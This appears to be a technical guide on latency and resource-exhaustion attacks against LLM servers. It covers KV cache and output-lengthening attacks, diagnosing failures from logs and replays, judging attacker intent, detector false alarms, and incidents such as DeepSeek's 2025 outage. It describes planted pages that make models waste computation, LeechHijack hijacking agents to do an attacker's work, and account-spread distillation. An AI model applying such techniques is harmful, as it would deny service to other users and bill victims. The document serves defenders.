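Output amplification is easier to compare across models than the over-generation factor of Manu and colleagues. The ordinary requests in the second formula are the control. If the tester instead compares a quiet server with one that receives extra requests, part of the delay would occur even if those requests were harmless.

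High amplification does not always delay other users. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a private server running Qwen3-8B by replacing half to three quarters of the requests with ones that produced very long outputs. Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token. The server admits new requests as old ones finish, so a long answer occupies one place in the batch without holding up the rest, but only while there is enough memory.

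In their main experiment, the researchers compared two published attacks that lengthen outputs, Engorgio and LoopLLM, with their own attack, which fills the shared KV cache. The table shows how long other users waited for the first token and how often the server had to set a request aside.

| Qwen3-8B server | Average wait | Wait exceeded by 1% of requests | Requests set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
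| No attack | 0.15 s | 0.27 s | 0 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s | 0.24 s | 0 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s | 58.05 s | 1,104 |
| KV cache attack | 11.05 s | 400.13 s | 618 |

LoopLLM, an attack on output length, made the average wait twelve times as long in this test, after causing a delay of only 3% to 5.7% in the earlier one. This result conflicts with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that such attacks have little effect on other users. The wait was probably longer this time because the server ran out of memory, as it had to set aside over a thousand requests. A load test that never fills the memory can therefore miss the most serious delays.

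The average can also hide long waits. With LoopLLM, the average wait was less than two seconds, but for one request in a hundred it was almost a minute. On another model, a very small number of users waited so long that the average was higher than the 99th-percentile wait. Testers should report the median and the longest waits as well as the average.

The result also depends on what other users are sending. The KV cache attack made the average wait about 76 times as long when those users sent short instructions, but 41 times as long when they had longer conversations, so testers should use a sample of their own traffic if they can.

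Several testing mistakes make a server look better than it is. If the tester waits for each answer before sending the next request, a slow server receives fewer requests and the queue stays short. Real users keep arriving, so the test should send requests on a fixed schedule. Requests that time out should be counted as long waits, not left out of the average. Sending the same document repeatedly can also lower the measured computation, because the server may reuse cached results.

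Testers should run load tests only on their own servers or with the provider's permission, because a test on a shared service could delay real customers' requests. A company that uses someone else's model can measure output amplification with a few requests, but it usually cannot measure the delay to other users.

### Why common tests miss the other failure

A needle-in-a-haystack test usually checks only whether the model finds one sentence in a long text. The answer is short, and nobody measures how long other users wait, so a model can get a perfect score while each request takes up half the server's memory. The test is also weak evidence of how the model handles hostile text. Jain and Velingker point out that existing long-input tests mostly measure average-case performance. Their scattered distractors cut Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy to almost nothing, which shows that a good average score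 is little evidence of good worst-case performance.

An ordinary load test has the opposite weakness. It counts any request answered in time as a success, including one whose fluent reply wrongly says the landlord pays. Wang and colleagues list delays, requests set aside and the attacker's cost as their measures, none of which would reveal a wrong answer. Many load tests also use random text or stop every answer at a fixed length, so there may be no correct answer to check.

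Operators can fix both problems with little extra work by recording tokens and waiting times during accuracy tests, and by mixing questions with known answers into the traffic during load tests. Those questions can also expose software faults that appear only under heavy load, like the one that garbled Zhipu's output.

### Evaluations that combine the tests

Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 run more than one of these tests on the same model, though often in a limited form.

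*GraphNIAH* varies length and the type of surrounding text separately. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at lengths from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, and between 41% and 50% with different types of text. But the types include essays, code and Wikipedia articles, so this mainly tests filler. Gao and colleagues come closer to fully combining length and competing text. Their look-alike passages did more harm in longer inputs, but they did not use an attacker who adapts. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) keeps length and task fixed and changes the number of distractors. Accuracy fell with more distractors for the one model in that experiment, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

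*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) adds misleading passages and other kinds of text to medical questions, at lengths of 1, 10 or 20 sentences. Longer misleading passages did more harm to GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B, while for Claude Sonnet 4 each increase in length mattered less than the one before. But a longer passage also contains more misleading material, so the experiment does not fully separate length from content. Some of the other kinds of text did about the same harm to GPT-4.1 and MedGemma at every length, which suggests that content explains much of the extra harm from longer misleading passages.

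Ghaffari and colleagues tested both length and distractors, but on different models. To test length, they gave GPT-4o passages of 100 to 1,000 sentences that included several false candidates. It answered all 10 questions correctly at 100 sentences and 8 of 10 at each greater length. Two errors in ten could easily be due to chance, and the added text was not purely neutral because of the false candidates.

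Other studies measure both accuracy and delay. Kinderman and colleagues measured how accuracy and the wait for the first token changed with input length. Their method adds a step to select passages, but the first token still arrived sooner once inputs reached about 32,000 tokens. They did not test hostile text or delays to other users. Miao and colleagues measured accuracy, output length and delays on a shared server in their study of Chatter Attack. Their study covers much of the worst-case and load tests, but it used short problems instead of long documents.

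None of these evaluations appears to run all three tests on one system, though there may be others that do. The main obstacle is probably access, since outsiders can test a commercial model's accuracy but only its provider can safely overload the servers. Researchers with their own machines could run all three tests on an open model, using the same 200 tasks for each.

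## Finding the cause of a failure in a running system

When users complain that the assistant is slow or talking nonsense, the operator should start by finding the request in the logs and checking the reply against the source document. "Slow" can mean that the request waited in a queue, that the model took a long time to read the input, or that it wrote thousands of reasoning tokens the user never saw. "Nonsense" can mean gibberish, a fluent wrong answer, or a correct answer the user didn't expect.

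### What the logs should contain

OWASP's advice on unbounded consumption recommends logging resource use and watching for unusual patterns. To find the cause of a failure afterwards, the operator needs a record of each request's input and output token counts, time to first token, stop reason, errors, model version, and account, along with the source of each passage.

The output count should include hidden reasoning. With a reasoning model, the operator should log both when the model produced its first token and when the user saw the first word, because minutes can pass between the two. The operator should also log queue time separately, or a busy server will look like a slow model. The stop reason records whether the answer ended normally, reached the output limit, timed out, or stopped because the user cancelled it.

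The table gives typical patterns.

| Likely cause | Tokens | Wait | Stop reason | What the failures have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length degradation | Long inputs, ordinary outputs | Normal for the length | Normal end | Long inputs from many sources |
| Text cut by an application | Fewer input tokens than the document contains | Normal | Normal end | The same application |
| Misleading passage | Ordinary | Normal | Normal end | One passage or author |
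| Text that adds work | Ordinary inputs, very long outputs | Long before the first visible word | Normal end or output limit | One passage, or similar requests |
| Traffic surge | Ordinary | Long for everyone | More timeouts | The time of day |
| Server fault | Varies | Varies | Varies | A machine, setting or software version |

The operator can find a misleading passage only by checking answers and comparing the sources behind the wrong ones.

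### Replaying the request

In a replay, the operator runs the request again with one thing changed. This requires the exact input the model received, including the standing instructions, the earlier messages and the passages a search tool fetched, since a new search may return different ones. If the request came from an agent, its tools should return their saved results, or the replay might send an email twice. Where privacy rules forbid storing the text, the operator can keep a fingerprint of each passage, a short code computed from its contents. Matching fingerprints show that several failures involved the same passage, but the operator can't run a replay from them.

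| Replay | If the problem goes away | If it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Same request when traffic is low | Load, a temporary fault or chance | The problem doesn't depend on heavy load |
| Irrelevant material removed | Length, or something in the removed text | The question, the remaining passages or the model |
| Suspect passage replaced with neutral text of equal length | The content of that passage | Length, or another passage |

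During each replay, the operator also sends the same machines short control questions with known answers. If the responses to these are also wrong or late, the server is the likely cause. If they are correct and on time, the input is the more likely cause.

Each version should run several times, because answers vary from run to run. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer in 9 of 10 runs before a change and 1 of 10 after it. If the change made no difference, a gap that large would occur about once in a thousand comparisons. A drop from 6 to 4 is little evidence that the change helped, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three.

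When no passage is an obvious cause, the operator can replace half of the passages with neutral text, check whether the problem persists, and repeat the process on the half that contains the cause. If a single passage is responsible, six rounds are enough to find it among 64. This method fails if the error occurs only when two passages are present together, such as a general repair clause and a lease for another building.

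In the property manager example, the tenant added old inspection reports and a forged amendment to the folder. The model answers that the landlord pays for the flood, even when server load is low. Removing the reports changes little, but replacing the amendment with neutral text of the same length reverses the answer. The operator now knows that the amendment determines the answer, but not whether the amendment is genuine.

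### Two invented cases

In the first case, users of a contract-review service complain of wrong answers. The operator checks a sample and finds that 4% of answers are wrong when the input is under 100,000 tokens and 17% when it is longer. Cost per token and output lengths are normal.

On a quiet server, the operator reruns 50 of the long inputs that the model answered wrongly, and it gets 43 wrong again. The other seven were probably chance errors, so later results should be compared with 43, not 50. Removing the irrelevant material reduces the number of wrong answers to 12. Replacing single passages with neutral text of equal length leaves it between 41 and 44, and the model answers all the control questions correctly. These results suggest length degradation.

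Some services send long requests to separate machines, and a fault in those machines would also produce errors only on long inputs. The control questions rule out such a fault only if they were sent to the same machines.

In the second case, accuracy holds steady but users complain of delays. The operator finds that 2% of requests produce 14,000 output tokens each, while the rest produce the usual 600. Out of 1,000 requests, then

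20 × 14,000 = 280,000 tokens

980 × 600 = 588,000 tokens

The 2% account for 280,000 of the 868,000 output tokens, or 32%. The average output has risen from 600 tokens to 868, but the median is still 600, so an operator who watches only the median would see no change.

The long requests take an even larger share of memory. Suppose every input has 1,000 tokens and the server writes 50 tokens a second per request. An ordinary request lasts 12 seconds and holds an average of 1,300 tokens in the KV cache. A long one lasts 280 seconds and holds an average of 8,000. Measured as memory multiplied by time, the 2% of requests that are long account for about 75% of total use.

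In the logs, 18 of the 20 long requests include the same page from a supplier's website, and they came from 16 accounts. When the operator replaces the page with neutral text of the same length, output falls to about 650 tokens, so the page causes most of the extra work. Blocking it would stop most of the excess at once. Suspending the 16 accounts would punish customers who had only asked about a product.

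The operator still doesn't know whether anyone meant the page to have this effect. The page may contain a puzzle planted to waste computation, or a badly formatted price table that the model struggles to read.

### Why one request cannot reveal intent

Users who want an answer can also put a heavy load on the system. Someone who pastes in a 900-page case file may use more memory than an attacker would risk using, and may do so again for every follow-up question. A researcher who asks for a difficult proof may keep the model reasoning for an hour.

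An attacker's requests, however, can look ordinary one at a time. The clearest examples come from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker might reach in a few months. The aim was to copy the model, but someone who wanted to overload a service could also spread requests across many accounts.

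When an attacker has planted a document, even the account that sent the request is misleading, because it belongs to the victim. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack called LeechHijack, which makes an agent carry out computation for the attacker while its outputs still look normal. The user's account is then charged for that computation.

### Evidence of intent

Evidence of intent comes from patterns across many requests and from facts outside them. Repetition is the easiest evidence to find but among the weakest, since a faulty script can cause it too. It is stronger evidence when the sender also adapts to being blocked. Such a script usually keeps failing in the same way after a block, while a person may reword the request or open a new account. The US agencies' advisory on distillation describes attempts to switch access routes automatically after a block.

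Coordination means many accounts act together, for example by signing up in the same hour, sharing a payment card, or sending near-identical text. Honest users can show similar patterns. Thirty students may submit the same assignment before a deadline, and a company's whole staff may appear to share one network address.

The operator can check the history of a planted source. Text is suspicious if human readers cannot see it or if its only purpose on the page is to occupy a model, and more suspicious if someone edits it soon after the operator introduces a filter. Who edited the text also matters, because the tenant benefits from a false amendment, unlike a cleaner who uploads the wrong file.

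The sender might gain a better answer, a free service, a rival's lost customers or a ransom. A possible gain can help explain a pattern but can't establish that there is one, since most people who would gain from a competitor's outage don't cause one.

OpenAI's account of a campaign in July 2026 combines several of these. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that the activity began at a low volume early in the month and grew until OpenAI disrupted it on July 28. The company linked more than 15,000 accounts to the campaign and described an attempt to copy the model behind ChatGPT, so coordination and gain are both present. OpenAI blamed the Chinese company Moonshot AI for at least part of the campaign, but it is uncertain who was behind the rest. Moonshot did not respond to the report.

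### Most alerts point to honest users

Software that picks out attackers automatically may flag mostly honest users, because honest users can far outnumber attackers. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers, and a detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It flags 90 attackers and 999 honest users, so about 92% of the people it flags are honest.

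*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor models, uses the term "base-rate fallacy" for ignoring how common malicious requests are when interpreting a detector's alerts. In its example, 8 of every 100 requests are malicious, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of both malicious and harmless requests. It flags about 7 malicious requests and 9 harmless ones, so most alerts are false even though attacks are fairly common.

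A detector can score well in published evaluations and still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines software meant to recognise agents under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless run about 88% of the time. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% of runs were attacks, only about one alert in 250 was true.

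The detector also wrongly flagged 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs. An overload detector would probably wrongly flag people with the longest documents more often than other users. A high rate of false alerts isn't inevitable, since more than half of the alerts from one simpler method, based on word frequencies, were correct at a 2% attack rate.

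A second, independent sign helps a great deal. Suppose that 80% of the flagged attackers share payment details with another flagged account, but only 2% of the flagged honest users do. Checking for shared payment details would leave 72 attackers and 20 honest users. About one in five of these accounts would still belong to an honest user, so the operator should slow them down or review them before cutting them off. Output tokens and memory use would not work as two independent signs, because a long answer raises both.

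### DeepSeek in January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, and within days its app was the most popular free app in Apple's store. On January 27 the service was failing, and the company said it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". The headline of Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025) gave both popularity and attacks as explanations.

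Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, doubted DeepSeek's account. He told InformationWeek that DeepSeek might have been unable to handle its legitimate users and have presented the outage as an attack. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the disruption to heavy traffic and to an underestimate of how much computation R1's reasoning would need. Their source is a post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance from the day before DeepSeek announced the attacks, so it is weak evidence that no attack took place.

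Two security companies, NSFOCUS and XLab, did observe hostile traffic. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) lists three waves against the address of DeepSeek's API on January 25, 26 and 27, and two against its chat service on January 20 and 25. Most of this traffic came from reflection attacks, in which the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers under the victim's address, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. XLab dated the first attacks to January 3 or 4, more than two weeks before R1 came out. In Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025), XLab reported that two botnets, networks of hijacked devices that attackers can hire, joined the attacks on January 30.

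This is good evidence of intent, because new users have no reason to send reflected traffic. NSFOCUS also reports that when DeepSeek moved its services to a new address on January 28, the attacks followed the same day. NSFOCUS, which sells protection against such attacks, attributes this to a skilled professional team. That conclusion seems too strong, because an attack tool that looks up the website's name would find the new address automatically.

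It is much harder to say how much of the disruption the attacks caused. The three waves against the API averaged 35 minutes each, less than two hours in total, yet the API platform was still unavailable on the evening of January 28. The attacks could still explain this if the service was slow to recover or if NSFOCUS missed some of them. DeepSeek responded by blocking new registrations. That relieves a service with too many users but does nothing against reflected traffic, which needs no account. It would also help against automated sign-ups, so the response doesn't show whether attacks or ordinary demand caused most of the disruption.

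Outsiders also could not establish who was responsible. Chinese state media cited experts who traced attacks to American addresses, but the BBC reported in *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* that it could not verify this claim. In a reflection attack, those addresses may belong only to the servers that sent the replies. Global Times reported in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* that XLab also saw many attempts to guess passwords, all from American addresses. Half of these addresses were exits from virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and XLab suggested a link to DeepSeek's restrictions on overseas mobile users.

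DeepSeek's internal records could have revealed more about the cause. Full network links and idle accelerators would point to a flood of junk traffic. Accelerators busy with short chats from new accounts would point to a surge of users, and a few accounts with enormous outputs would point to prompts that use a lot of compute. None of the attack traffic that the two companies described publicly involved such prompts. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) notes that DeepSeek did not specify the nature of the attacks or the attackers. In its incident log, DeepSeek (2025) wrote several times that it had identified "the issue" without naming it, and closed the incident on February 8.

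We may never know who paid for the botnet attacks on DeepSeek. One of the two botnets, Rapper Bot, carried out attacks for hire, and the Oregon man accused of running it signed a plea agreement in August 2026, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026). KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that he had admitted deleting its attack logs about once a week, and investigators had data starting only in April 2025, over two months after the attacks.

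### Outages and an unexpected bill in 2026

An outage alone is now weaker evidence of an attack, because outages have become more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an analysis by the measurement company Ookla, which counted the days on which US user complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. The total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Part of the rise may reflect growth, since a service with more users gets more complaints about the same fault.

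DeepSeek had another long outage in March 2026. Caixin Global (2026) linked it to a surge in demand for AI in China, while Free Press Journal's *China's AI Chatbot DeepSeek Suffers Longest Outage* reported that the cause was unclear.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed on the same morning in September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and Grok's developer an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, which also affected other companies that use it. These are ordinary explanations, though the timing could easily have suggested a coordinated attack. It has not been publicly confirmed whether the three outages had a common cause.

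A theft in February 2026 left clearer evidence in the victim's bill. A three-person startup in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on Google's cloud services. According to Techzine, which cites the developer's own account, someone used the company's stolen Gemini key to run up $82,314 in charges in two days, mostly for generating images and text. The thief may have wanted free use of the model or something to resell, and not have cared about the bill, but the startup could cancel the key without knowing the motive.
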